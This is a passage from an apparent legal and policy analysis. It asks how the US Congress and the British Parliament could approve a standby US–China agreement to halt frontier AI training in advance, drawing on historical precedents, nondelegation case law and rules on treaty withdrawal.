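In February 1792 the U.S. Congress allowed the Postmaster General to arrange with postmasters "in any foreign country" for the exchange of letters and packets. The permission was one sentence in a long postal law that was to last only two years. That same year the Postmaster General made a two-year agreement with Britain, which was acting for Canada. *U.S. Agreement Practice 1776–1826*, a table of the country's early agreements, lists it as authorized by the postal law rather than approved by the Senate. Congress risked little, because a bad agreement would likely have meant at worst two years of poor mail service.

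Tariffs were much more important. Until the 1930s Congress set them item by item, and in 1930 it raised many of them sharply. In March 1934 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for power to negotiate lower tariffs with other governments. He argued that a promise "to which prompt effect cannot be given" is worth less in a negotiation, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Extend the Authority of the President Under Section 350* later repeated the argument. Supporters of a standby agreement could likewise argue that Beijing would give less weight to an American promise to halt if the United States couldn't carry it out promptly.

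The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which became law that June, let the president sign a trade agreement and then proclaim the new duties himself. Congress barred him from raising or lowering any existing rate by more than 50 percent, so a duty of 40 percent could fall no lower than 20 percent. He also couldn't move goods between the dutiable and duty-free lists, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Extension of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act*.

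The act also limited the president's authority to three years, a limit the House had added, as the Senate Finance Committee noted in 1934. Under provisions later collected in the U.S. Code, each agreement had to let either side end it after no more than three years, and after that on no more than six months' notice. Congress could not vote on individual agreements, but it could refuse to renew the president's authority to make more.

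Critics called the act unconstitutional and undemocratic, according to *Who Decides*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper on the trade debates of 1934 and 1974. But Congress renewed it repeatedly, and by the mid-1950s had extended the authority to June 1958. The United States had signed 32 agreements with 27 countries under the act by 1945, and it joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 on the same authority.

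The act is the best evidence that Congress will give up its later vote on something that matters to powerful industries. It also solved an enforcement problem that a halt would face, because the president could proclaim a lower duty and the existing customs service would collect it. A halt law could copy part of this design by authorizing any agreement that capped training runs within a stated range. But the 50 percent limit controlled most of what a tariff agreement could do to an American company. A limit on the size of training runs would not cover inspections, banned research or penalties, so Congress would have to set limits on those too.

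### Nuclear cooperation and the ninety-day wait

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the president to conclude agreements under which the United States exports reactors, nuclear fuel and related equipment, provided the agreements meet nine conditions. For example, the partner must promise not to use the material for weapons and not to pass it to a third country without American consent.

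Congress also reviews each text under a report-and-wait rule. The president sends the proposed agreement to the two foreign affairs committees for at least 30 days of consultation, along with an assessment of the risk that it will help to spread nuclear weapons. Over the next 60 days, the committees must hold hearings and make a recommendation. The agreement can then take effect unless Congress has passed a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto, as he can under the Iran review law. An agreement that does not meet all nine conditions can take effect only if Congress passes a law approving it, as it did for India in 2008.

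The waiting period lasts longer than 90 calendar days because the law excludes any break of more than three days by either house. Barack Obama sent Congress an agreement with Russia in May 2010, and the waiting period did not end until December. The Bush administration had submitted the same agreement two years earlier but withdrew it after Russia invaded Georgia. The agreement entered into force in January 2011, more than two and a half years after the governments signed it.

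Congress has never stopped an agreement by passing a resolution of disapproval, but it has delayed the practical effect of one. It let the first nuclear cooperation agreement with China take effect in 1985, but passed a law that blocked exports until the president certified, among other things, that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. No president did so until January 1998. Congress could similarly allow a halt agreement to enter into force but withhold money or enforcement powers until China met some further condition.

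Section 123 fits a halt better than the tariff law in one respect, because its conditions deal with a dangerous technology and a partner's promises about it. But its waiting period only delays exports, while the same wait in a halt law would let training continue. A 30-day review on the Iran model would have the same problem. Congress could avoid this by reviewing a standby text when governments sign it and not requiring a second wait when the text is activated.

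A domestic law can sometimes allow the president to make an international agreement that the law doesn't mention. In a 2008 paper for the research institute Resources for the Future, the former American climate negotiator Nigel Purvis describes how the United States joined a convention on cross-border air pollution. Congress never authorized the talks or approved the result. The president could join alone because the Clean Air Act already gave regulators enough power to meet US commitments. If Congress passed a law for purely domestic reasons that let an agency cap training runs, a president could probably use it to support an agreement with China.

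### Forces for the Security Council

The founders of the United Nations wanted the Security Council to be able to use force against an aggressor. Article 43 of the UN Charter therefore requires member states to make forces available to the Council under "special agreements", which each state approves under its own law. In 1945, some American senators wanted to know who would approve these agreements and who would decide to send the troops. During the Senate's debate on the Charter, Harry Truman promised to ask both houses for legislation approving any such agreement he made.

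Congress put that promise into law in December 1945, in section 6 of the UN Participation Act. The president may negotiate an agreement with the Security Council, but Congress must approve it by statute or joint resolution, according to the U.S. Code's *Use of armed forces; limitations*. The agreement must cover the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and rough location, and any bases or rights of passage the United States will provide.

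Once Congress has approved an agreement, the president "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to provide the promised forces when the Council calls for them (U.S. Code). This matters for a halt because Congress would vote once on a fixed text, perhaps years before any war, and activation would need no second vote. Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana proposed an amendment to require a second vote, but the Senate heavily rejected it.

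Congress protected itself in two ways. Section 6 does not authorize the president to send the Council more than the approved agreement promises, so an agreement for one division would not have covered a second. The United States also has a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could never call up American troops against the president's wishes. MIRI's US-China draft includes a similar veto over permanent changes to the training limits, but its multilateral draft does not. A senator who accepted section 6 might reasonably object to that omission.

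The agreements failed before Congress had anything to vote on. The Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members, to work out the principles on which governments would supply forces. The committee reported in April 1947 that its members disagreed on several central points. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute forces of the same size and type, while the United States wanted contributions that were comparable overall but drew on each country's strengths. The Soviet proposal would have limited the American contribution of ships and aircraft to what the weakest contributor could match. The members also disagreed about whether the forces could use bases abroad and how soon they must go home after an operation.

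By the middle of 1948 the committee was deadlocked over military planning. The Cold War made the differences much harder to settle, because each side suspected that the other would use a UN force to station troops near its borders. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman sent American forces with the Security Council's support but without a section 6 agreement or a vote in Congress.

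Section 6 is still law. It shows that Congress was once willing to approve a military commitment in advance and let others decide when to activate it, at least shortly after a world war and with an American veto. It doesn't show whether Congress would have approved an actual agreement, or whether a later president and Congress would have honored one when required to act. It also gives little reason for optimism about the diplomacy, because Washington and Moscow could not agree on a text even though the United States had a domestic procedure ready and the charter required them to negotiate.

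### What the Senate promised in 1792

The Senate's experience with advance approval began under George Washington. American envoys were about to negotiate with Spain over navigation of the Mississippi, whose mouth Spain controlled, when Spain asked to discuss trade as well. In March 1792 Washington showed the Senate his proposed instructions on trade and asked whether it would consent to a treaty that followed them. Two-thirds of the senators agreed that they "will advise and consent to the ratification of such treaty" as the envoys made in line with the instructions, as quoted in *The Senate and Treaties*, a history of the Senate's early treaty work.

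The promise covered less than it seemed to, because Washington never showed the Senate the envoys' instructions on boundaries or the river, the main points in dispute. The talks lasted three years, and Thomas Pinckney replaced the original envoys. After Pinckney signed a treaty in October 1795, Washington sent it to the Senate like any other, and the Senate approved it unanimously early in 1796.

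In May 1792, when Algiers was holding thirteen Americans captive, Washington asked the Senate whether it would approve a treaty that ransomed them for up to $40,000, and another that bought peace for $25,000 at signature and $25,000 a year. He also asked what limits the Senate would set if it rejected those terms (Washington, in *Payment to Algiers*). According to *The Senate and Treaties*, the Senate replied that it would accept $25,000 at signature and $40,000 a year for peace, and up to $25,000 for the captives.

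Before making this promise, the Senate had argued with Washington about whether to consult the House. Senators were willing to approve a treaty but did not want the House to vote the money first, because that might give representatives a permanent claim to share in treaty-making. They also worried about leaks from the House, but Washington did not trust the Senate to keep a secret either. Thomas Jefferson recorded that Senator Ralph Izard told the president about the matter at dinner, raising his voice until the French minister could have heard him. Washington had already said in February 1791 that he would act on the captives once Congress had provided the money (Washington, in *Special Message*). He kept to this, and both houses voted $50,000 on the last day of the session in May 1792.

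The American negotiators signed a treaty with Algiers in September 1795. It cost considerably more than the Senate had authorized, but a Senate committee recommended it anyway, and the Senate approved it by a very large majority on March 2, 1796. The advance limits therefore did little to bind the Senate, which could accept worse terms than it had promised to accept and could also have rejected the treaty.

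The worry about leaks would also apply to a halt. A law that authorized an agreement within set limits would have to state those limits, and China could then see how weak a cap Congress would accept. The tariff law had the same drawback, but it mattered less because the president could offer different cuts on thousands of products.

### Why the Senate kept its vote in 1905

By the end of the nineteenth century, many governments were promising to send some disputes to international arbitration. Theodore Roosevelt's secretary of state, John Hay, signed almost identical arbitration treaties with France, Germany, Britain and other countries. Each government promised to send certain legal disputes to a court in The Hague, after making a "special agreement" that defined the question for the judges.

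The treaties would have let the president make each special agreement on his own. In February 1905 the Senate voted 50 to 9 to change the word "agreement" to "treaty", so that every dispute would need another two-thirds vote. Roosevelt thought this made the treaties useless and refused to go ahead with them. In 1908 his next secretary of state, Elihu Root, accepted the Senate's demand and negotiated new treaties under which it would approve each special agreement.

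Summers writes in *The Senate and the Arbitration and Adjudication of International Disputes* that the Senate often insisted on approving later agreements separately under arbitration treaties. For example, when it approved the 1907 Hague convention on settling disputes, it added a reservation that the United States would go to the Hague court only under separate arbitration treaties. But Summers adds that the Senate sometimes approves a treaty under which later executive agreements are plainly expected. The president can then send a dispute under that treaty to arbitration without another Senate vote, unless the treaty requires one.

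The Senate made a weaker attempt to keep the same power over climate agreements. Its understanding that later climate targets would come back to it, which Steven Groves cited against the Paris Agreement, rested on a written reply from George H. W. Bush's administration in 1992. The Senate never made this a formal condition. Purvis argues that the exchange did not legally bind later presidents, though he thinks it would be hard to ignore in practice.

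A standby treaty would face the same resistance. Senators would be consenting to a general promise and letting someone else decide when it applied, which is roughly what they refused to do in 1905. Under Hay's treaties, however, the Senate could not know which disputes a future president might send to arbitration. A standby halt treaty could list every obligation and leave open only the date it takes effect, so senators would be leaving much less for others to decide.

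### Can the Senate consent before there is a treaty?

Galbraith (2012), a law professor, argues in *Prospective Advice and Consent* that the Constitution allows the Senate to vote on a treaty before the president negotiates and signs it. The Treaty Clause gives the president power "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate, to make Treaties", provided that two-thirds of the senators present concur. It does not specify when they must concur or how detailed their consent must be. Galbraith also relies on historical context and later practice. She proposes that the Senate sometimes consent in broad terms before negotiations begin. She argues that this would prevent the indefinite delays that kill major treaties and let American negotiators bargain from a stronger position.

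If she is right, 67 senators could authorize a halt treaty within stated limits, and a president could later negotiate, sign and ratify one without returning to the Senate. The 1792 resolution on Spain is evidence for her view, because it shows that senators who had lived through the writing of the Constitution saw nothing improper in committing themselves before a treaty existed.

The best objection to consenting in advance is that the two-thirds vote is meant to check what the president has actually agreed to. Senators who consent to a broad description of a treaty have not seen the bargains the president will make to get it. The president would also decide whether his own treaty matched the description. Webb, in *Treaty-Making and the President's Obligation to Seek the Advice and Consent*, reads the Treaty Clause as requiring the Senate's advice before and during negotiations, but ties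 its consent to specific agreements. On this view, a broad resolution of support passed before negotiations would be advice rather than consent.

The events of the 1790s support this objection at least as much as they support Galbraith. The Senate said that it *would* consent to a treaty with Spain, not that it did consent, and Washington still submitted the finished text. Practice has followed that pattern for more than two centuries. Galbraith can reply that this practice is not binding, and that the Senate gives up only what it chooses to. That is a fair answer as far as the Senate's own interests go, but the two-thirds rule also protects the people who will live under a treaty, and senators may have no right to waive that protection for them.

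A standby agreement may not need Galbraith's theory. If governments finish and sign the text first, the Senate can approve it in the ordinary way and leave the main obligations inactive. The theory matters only if the Senate has to act while important articles are still blank.

### Three attempts to extend fast track

Since Congress created the fast track for trade agreements in 1974, scholars have proposed using it for other agreements. Ronald Lehmann argued for using it for arms control in a 1989 Yale Law Journal note, *Reinterpreting Advice and Consent*. Congress did not take up the idea. The Senate approved the main nuclear treaties that followed, START I in 1992, START II in 1996 and New START in 2010, by the usual two-thirds vote.

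Purvis proposed a "Climate Protection Authority" in his 2008 paper. Congress would set negotiating goals in a law limiting American emissions, and promise any resulting agreement a fast-track vote in both houses within ninety days. It could also agree in advance to a stricter limit that would apply if other large emitters did their share. Purvis thought this conditional offer would give other governments a reason to make concessions. In that version, Congress would keep the final decision on whether an agreement met its terms.

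Purvis went further in January 2009, when he and William Antholis of the Brookings Institution wrote in *The Case for a Climate Protection Authority* (Antholis and Purvis 2009) that Congress should "preapprove" agreements that met its conditions. These could take effect either with no further review or after a fast-track vote. This is real pre-authorization, close to what a halt law might do. By June, *The Case for Climate Protection Authority* (Purvis 2009) still offered both options but described the fast-track vote as more likely. Purvis did not explain the change, but Congress was surely more likely to accept a proposal that left its members a vote.

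The plan depended on a climate law that never passed. In 2008 Purvis had reported that most experts expected Congress to enact one within a few years. The House passed a bill in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, but Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010 without holding a vote. That autumn Purvis wrote about a new cause of "Global Climate Gridlock" in Resources magazine (2010). Obama eventually joined the Paris Agreement without asking Congress. If supporters of an AI halt attach pre-authorization to a larger AI bill, they too risk losing it if that bill fails, although the larger bill might be the only way to get the enforcement powers they need.

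Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, proposed that agreements presidents now make alone go through an administrative process with more openness and public participation. Other agreements would go to Congress as treaties, as ordinary congressional-executive agreements or on an expanded fast track. Congress has not created either the new process or the wider fast track. The closest it has come is the 2022 reform of the reporting rules, which added no new vote.

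None of these three proposals became law, and two of them would still have required a vote on the finished agreement. The older laws are more useful models because Congress passed them.

### How close are the precedents to a halt?

| Precedent | How narrow was the authority? | Did lawmakers have a fixed text when they gave it? | Was another vote needed? | Was it used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal law, 1792 | Exchange of mail, for two years | No | No | Yes, the same year |
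| Senate resolution on Spain, 1792 | A treaty following approved instructions on trade | No | Yes, in 1796 | Yes |
| Senate resolution on Algiers, 1792 | Ransom and peace within set prices | No | Yes, in 1796 | Yes, above the agreed prices |
| Trade agreements act, 1934 | Tariff changes of up to 50 percent, for three years at a time | No | No | Yes, 32 agreements by 1945 |
| Nuclear cooperation, section 123 | Nuclear trade under nine conditions | No, but Congress reviews each text | Only to block it | Yes, many times |
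| UN forces, section 6, 1945 | Forces listed in an approved agreement | It would have had one | Once for the text, none to use the forces | Never |

The laws that let presidents make agreements without a later vote in Congress covered subjects whose limits could be stated in a sentence or two, and they expired quickly unless Congress renewed them. For nuclear cooperation, which is more complicated and dangerous, Congress kept the right to examine each agreement before it took effect. A halt agreement would be more intrusive than any of these agreements, so Congress would probably insist on at least as much review as it has under section 123.

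Section 6 gave Congress the most control over the text and required the least from it at activation, which is what a standby agreement would need. It is the only one in the table that was never used, because the governments could not agree on a text. The tariff law avoided that difficulty by authorizing the president before the talks began. A halt law could do the same, but Congress would then be approving inspections and research bans before anyone had drafted them.

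## What limits a Congress that wants to approve a halt in advance?

Congress can probably approve a halt agreement years early and leave activation to the president, provided it states clearly what he may agree to and what he may forbid companies to do. The courts have rarely stopped Congress from delegating power. Keeping control afterwards is harder, because Congress cannot reserve the power to cancel an activation by simple majority vote, and a president who dislikes the halt can decline to activate it and can probably withdraw from it.

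### How much power Congress can give away

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But it may let officials work out how to apply a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the U.S. Supreme Court set in a 1928 tariff case. Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the officials' authority, according to the official summary of the Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

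The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In one of those decisions, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a law that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but did not say when he should do so. A law that let a president halt AI training whenever he chose would have the same flaw.

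In 2019 four justices showed interest in a stricter test, and *Consumers' Research* gave the Court a chance to adopt one. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount. In June 2025 the Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the FCC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on the payments, but the majority did not require one. By the same reasoning, Congress probably would not have to write 10²⁴ FLOP into a halt law, although a number would make the law safer from challenge.

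The Court also accepted the FCC's use of a private company to help run the fund, because the company gave only non-binding advice and the commission made all the decisions. The MIRI drafts let an international council change the training thresholds. If those changes automatically became American law, the council would be doing much more than advising.

In 2006, a federal appeals court considered a similar problem under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. After the United States ratified that treaty, its members agreed on conditions for exempting a pesticide from the treaty's ban. An environmental group asked the court to enforce those conditions against the US government. The court refused, partly because treating such decisions as domestic law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation. Congress could avoid this problem by having an American agency adopt each new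 threshold before it bound companies. But that would take time, and if the agency refused, the United States would breach the halt agreement.

### Does the Constitution allow more in foreign affairs?

In 1934 Congress let Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. An arms exporter argued that Congress had given the president too much of its power. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld the law and said that Congress must often allow a president more discretion in foreign affairs than it could at home.

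Today's justices disagree about how far that reasoning goes, most recently in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case on Trump's emergency tariffs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, read *Curtiss-Wright* broadly. He argued that Congress has given presidents wide authority in foreign affairs since the founding, and that the Court has never held those laws to the strict limits that apply at home. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the 1934 law was quite narrow. It covered one class of goods and two countries, and Roosevelt had to consult other governments in the Americas before making his finding. Gorsuch would relax the rules only where the president has constitutional powers of his own.

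A halt law would only partly concern foreign affairs. Deciding when to conclude an agreement with China is up to the president on any view, but fining a California laboratory for a training run is ordinary regulation of industry, which belongs to Congress.

Even Justice Clarence Thomas, who would let Congress delegate almost all of its tariff power, might object to a vague ban on training. He argues that the nondelegation doctrine applies only to rules for taking away life, liberty or property, and that importing goods is a privilege. A rule that stops a company from using its own computers on its own premises looks much more like a restriction on property than a tariff does.

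### What the tariff ruling decided

The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress may delegate. *Learning Resources* addressed a separate question: which powers Congress had delegated in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" or "prohibit" imports, among other things. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

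The binding part of the decision is fairly narrow. Six justices agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive action of great economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters thought the act clearly authorized tariffs, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs laws in any case. No majority has therefore decided whether the doctrine applies to those laws.

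A halt law should have little trouble with this ruling if it explicitly names the powers it gives the president. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it mentions duties explicitly and sets limits. One law, for example, allows a surcharge of at most 15 percent for 150 days. A law that let the president prohibit training runs above a stated size would be much safer than one that let him "regulate AI in line with international agreements", which would invite a challenge. Roberts, writing for only three justices on this point, also refused to read emergency laws more generously than others, so a crisis may not make up for vague wording.

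After losing the case, Trump imposed new tariffs under the 150-day law. That law applies when the country has "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. Trump cited trade deficits, which his lawyers had earlier told an appeals court were "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain how far courts would defer to a president's finding that the law's condition has been met. If a halt depended on a "serious AI incident", laboratories could similarly argue in court that no such incident had occurred.

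### A fixed text or a list of aims?

The courts would very probably uphold a law that approved the complete text of a halt agreement with China and banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the day the president found that a specified event had happened. Congress would have made the policy choices and left the president to determine a fact, as it has done since the early republic. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld a law that revived restrictions on British trade after the president proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with American shipping and Britain had not. Justice Gorsuch, who favors a stricter nondelegation test than the Court applies, describes such early trade laws without objection.

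Now suppose the law approved any agreement that bound China, provided for inspections and reduced the danger from frontier training. It would probably pass the intelligible-principle test too, because those aims state a policy. But "reduced the danger" hardly limits the president, who could agree with Beijing to ban a whole field of research and then claim the power to prosecute Americans for publishing it. Judges could accept the agreement and still find that Congress had never clearly authorized the prosecutions, which would leave the United States unable to keep its promise to China.

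Congress has written both loose and strict authorizations. The Foreign Assistance Act lets the president provide military aid on whatever terms he decides will strengthen American security. The CLOUD Act of 2018 sets detailed requirements for agreements on access to electronic data and allows them only with countries that have strong privacy protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). But neither law lets a president create new crimes by agreement, so they are better precedents for letting him conclude a halt than for letting him enforce one. To give him room to bargain, Congress could leave the international terms fairly open and still list exactly what he may forbid at home.

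### Why a majority could not cancel an activation

Members who approved a halt in advance might want the power to cancel it if a president activated it for a bad reason. Congress used to keep this kind of power by writing "legislative vetoes" into its laws. These let one house, or both together, cancel an executive decision without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha came from Kenya to study and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House did so. The Court held that the House had in effect made law, which Congress can do only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later, the Court applied the same rule to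 a veto that required both houses.

Congress could therefore cancel an activation only by joint resolution, which a president who had just activated a halt would presumably veto. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators could keep the halt in force. The same number could have saved the Iran deal in 2015 by sustaining a veto.

Trump benefited from this in 2019, when he declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall. The emergencies law had originally let both houses end an emergency without the president, but after *Chadha* Congress changed it to require a joint resolution. Both houses voted to end Trump's emergency, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell more than 30 votes short of overriding him.

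| Control that Congress might write into a halt law | Votes needed to stop the halt | Valid after *Chadha*? |
|---|---|---|
| Either house may cancel activation | A majority in one house | No |
| Both houses may cancel it without the president | A majority in each house | No |
| Congress may cancel it by joint resolution | A majority in each house if the president signs, two-thirds of each if he vetoes | Yes |
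| The halt expires unless Congress extends it | A majority in either house, by refusing to extend | Yes |
| Activation requires a new law | A majority in either house, by refusing to pass it | Yes |

The joint resolution, which Congress also uses under section 123, leaves the president with most of the control, even if each chamber's rules guarantee a quick vote.

An expiry date would give Congress much more control without delaying the start of the halt. Under the 150-day tariff law, for example, only Congress can extend the surcharge. But if a halt expired after 150 days, China would know that the United States could soon be free of it if Congress did nothing. A longer period, perhaps two years, would reassure China, but Congress would have to wait longer for a mistaken activation to expire.

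If the halt were a treaty, *Chadha* probably would not bar the Senate from consenting on the condition that it vote again before the halt is activated. The Court listed consent to treaties among the few things the Constitution lets one house do alone.

### What Congress cannot make a president do

Congress can offer a president authority but probably cannot make him use it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress may not dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of international talks. In its view, Congress can only offer him inducements he may turn down, such as the fast vote in trade law.

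One appeals court took a similar position on a 1989 law that told the secretary of state to start talks with other countries on protecting sea turtles. When an environmental group sued to enforce the law, the court held that the instruction violated the separation of powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has continued to pass laws requiring presidents to seek particular agreements. Presidents have signed some without objection and announced that they would treat others as non-binding.

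A president can also refuse to ratify a finished agreement, as Taft did in 1912. Congress might try to remove the president's discretion by writing that he "shall" activate the halt when a certain event occurs. But he could deny that the event had occurred, and judges would be reluctant to order him to send a notice to Beijing.

Congress has more power over companies. It could pass an ordinary law that caps training from a fixed date, without waiting for activation, but the president would still control the prosecutors.

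Less forceful measures sometimes work. Non-binding resolutions in Congress helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the World Bank. Congress also often directs American representatives in international organizations to use the country's "voice and vote" for particular ends. It could direct the American member of a halt council in the same way, but presidents have sometimes raised constitutional objections to such directions as well.

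### How long approval lasts

If Congress approved a standby agreement in 2027 and set no expiry date, a president could still use the approval in 2032. A later Congress could repeal it, but the president could veto the repeal. Gorsuch warned in *Learning Resources* that a power the executive has gained "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Kavanaugh answered that Congress can use its control of spending, since either house alone can insist on limits before it approves money. A halt would be vulnerable to that tactic because inspectors need funding every year, and the House could refuse to provide it even while the training cap remained law.

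A president who wants to end a halt has an easier task. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mainly by law professors, notes that the Constitution sets out how to make treaties but does not mention leaving them. Jimmy Carter announced in December 1978 that he would end the defense treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued him.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices considered the dispute a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a whole had not yet opposed the president. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed their case. In *Rejoining Treaties*, Galbraith (2020) accepts that historical practice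 supports withdrawal by the president alone, at least when the withdrawal complies with international law.

Congress has tried to prevent this for NATO. Under a law of December 2023, a president may not leave the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and may not spend federal money on leaving. Powell's objection would no longer apply, because Congress has now taken a position. A president who left anyway would also fall into the category, of Justice Jackson's three, in which presidential power is weakest.

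But the executive branch has already disregarded a milder restriction. In 2019 Congress required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and in September the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) observes that few scholars have considered what happens when a president defies such a law, and suggests that Congress could turn to the Supreme Court. Even if the Court took the case and ruled for Congress, laboratories could resume training long before the ruling.

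If the training cap applied only while the agreement was in force, withdrawal would free the laboratories from it. If the cap applied whether or not the agreement was in force, American companies would remain bound after China's promise had lapsed. That would give a president a strong reason to stay in the agreement, or to ask Congress to repeal the cap before withdrawing.

### Can a later president rejoin without a new vote?

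Galbraith argues that, except in limited circumstances, the Senate's consent to a treaty remains effective after a president withdraws, so a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote. In Lawfare, she applied this argument to the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1993. The Biden administration decided in 2021 not to rejoin, so the argument went untested.

The same question now arises for the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. Trump announced on January 7, 2026 that the United States would withdraw. Levine's *Signed with Advice and Consent, Withdrawn Without* examines his authority to leave and the prospects for returning. If Galbraith is right, the next president could rejoin by relying on the 1992 vote. Otherwise, rejoining might require 67 Senate votes, which seem hard to get.

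Supporters of reusing old consent argue that the Senate authorized ratification of a particular text and set no deadline. Presidents already rely on consent given by earlier Senates, as with the Genocide Convention, which the United States joined almost three years after the vote. An opponent can reply that the Senate approved joining once, and that rejoining after decades is a new commitment that today's senators have never considered. Galbraith's position is persuasive when the text has not changed and the absence has been short, but less so for a halt agreement whose thresholds have changed several times since the vote.

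The Senate could settle whether its consent to a standby treaty survives withdrawal by addressing the question in its resolution, and Congress could do the same in a statute. Letting a president rejoin without new approval would make a withdrawal easier to reverse, but membership could then change with each new president, as it has under the Paris Agreement. Levine warns that international commitments become less reliable when one person can decide to leave. China would consider that when deciding whether to dismantle its training clusters or only switch them off.

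## How do other countries approve treaties, and could they do so early?

Most governments can approve a treaty faster and with fewer votes than the United States can. Hathaway compared the constitutions in force around the world in 2007 and found that 124 countries put treaties to the same legislative vote as ordinary laws. Besides the United States, only Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines required a supermajority, and none of those five trains frontier AI models.

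Who can stop ratification, and by when, matters more than the size of the vote. In Britain only the House of Commons can block a treaty, and it never has. German, Dutch and Japanese governments need a majority in parliament, which they usually have. Approval is harder in the European Union, because a halt might need the consent of every member state as well as the European Parliament. In China the Communist Party leadership decides, and a committee that meets about every two months confirms the decision. All of them could probably approve the text of a standby agreement early and let the executive decide when to activate it.

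### Britain's 21 sitting days

A British government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote. According to PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, governments have by custom shown treaties to Parliament first since 1924. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* made the custom law. A minister gives Parliament the text and an explanatory memorandum. The government may then ratify unless either house votes against the treaty within 21 sitting days, meaning days when both houses sit. This period lasts about five weeks in term time and much longer if it includes a summer recess.

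A vote against the treaty in the House of Lords has little effect, because a minister can override it with a written explanation. If the House of Commons votes against, the minister must explain why the government still wants to ratify, and the Commons gets another 21 sitting days to object. The Commons could in theory keep objecting forever, but according to *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith, 2025), it has never objected even once. Lord Goldsmith, who then chaired the Lords committee on international agreements, called the power "more theoretical than real" in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). Governments tend to refuse the Commons time to debate treaties, and the Commons can't vote on a treaty without a debate.

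Section 22 of the act also lets a minister skip the wait and ratify at once in a case the minister thinks exceptional, unless either house has already voted against the treaty. Parliament might not see the text or the minister's reasons until after ratification. Liz Truss, then foreign secretary, used this power on July 6, 2022, one day after NATO governments signed the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden. Truss (2022) told Parliament that both countries were at risk from Russia and that she wanted to ratify before the summer recess. UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lists only one other agreement approved this way, a deal with France on small-boat crossings in August 2025, and notes that the law does not define "exceptional". If a migration agreement qualified, a halt agreement after a serious AI accident surely would too.

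The 2010 act is also unusually well suited to later activation, because it does not apply to a "decision or similar instrument made under a treaty" unless the decision amends or replaces the treaty. Parliament could therefore consider a standby agreement once, perhaps years ahead, and a later decision to activate it would not start another 21 days. It is less certain how the act would treat changes to the training cap. If the agreement lets an international council set the cap, a new cap is probably a decision under the treaty. If the number is in the treaty text, changing it amends the treaty, and the 21-day period may start again.

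Ratification alone would not let ministers stop a training run at Google DeepMind in London, because treaties do not change British law until Parliament legislates. But Parliament can legislate in a day when the government wants it to. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, it interrupted its Easter recess to pass a law letting ministers direct steel companies to keep their furnaces running. The US Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952 because he had no such law.

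This speed leaves little time for scrutiny. According to Westminster Brief, Goldsmith's committee had just over three weeks to report on the treaty transferring the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, and another member recalled a report for which it took no evidence. Governments allow three or four months for free trade agreements, as a concession. Parliament could have at least that long to examine a standby agreement, because it would receive the agreement before anyone needed it.

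### Germany's approving statute

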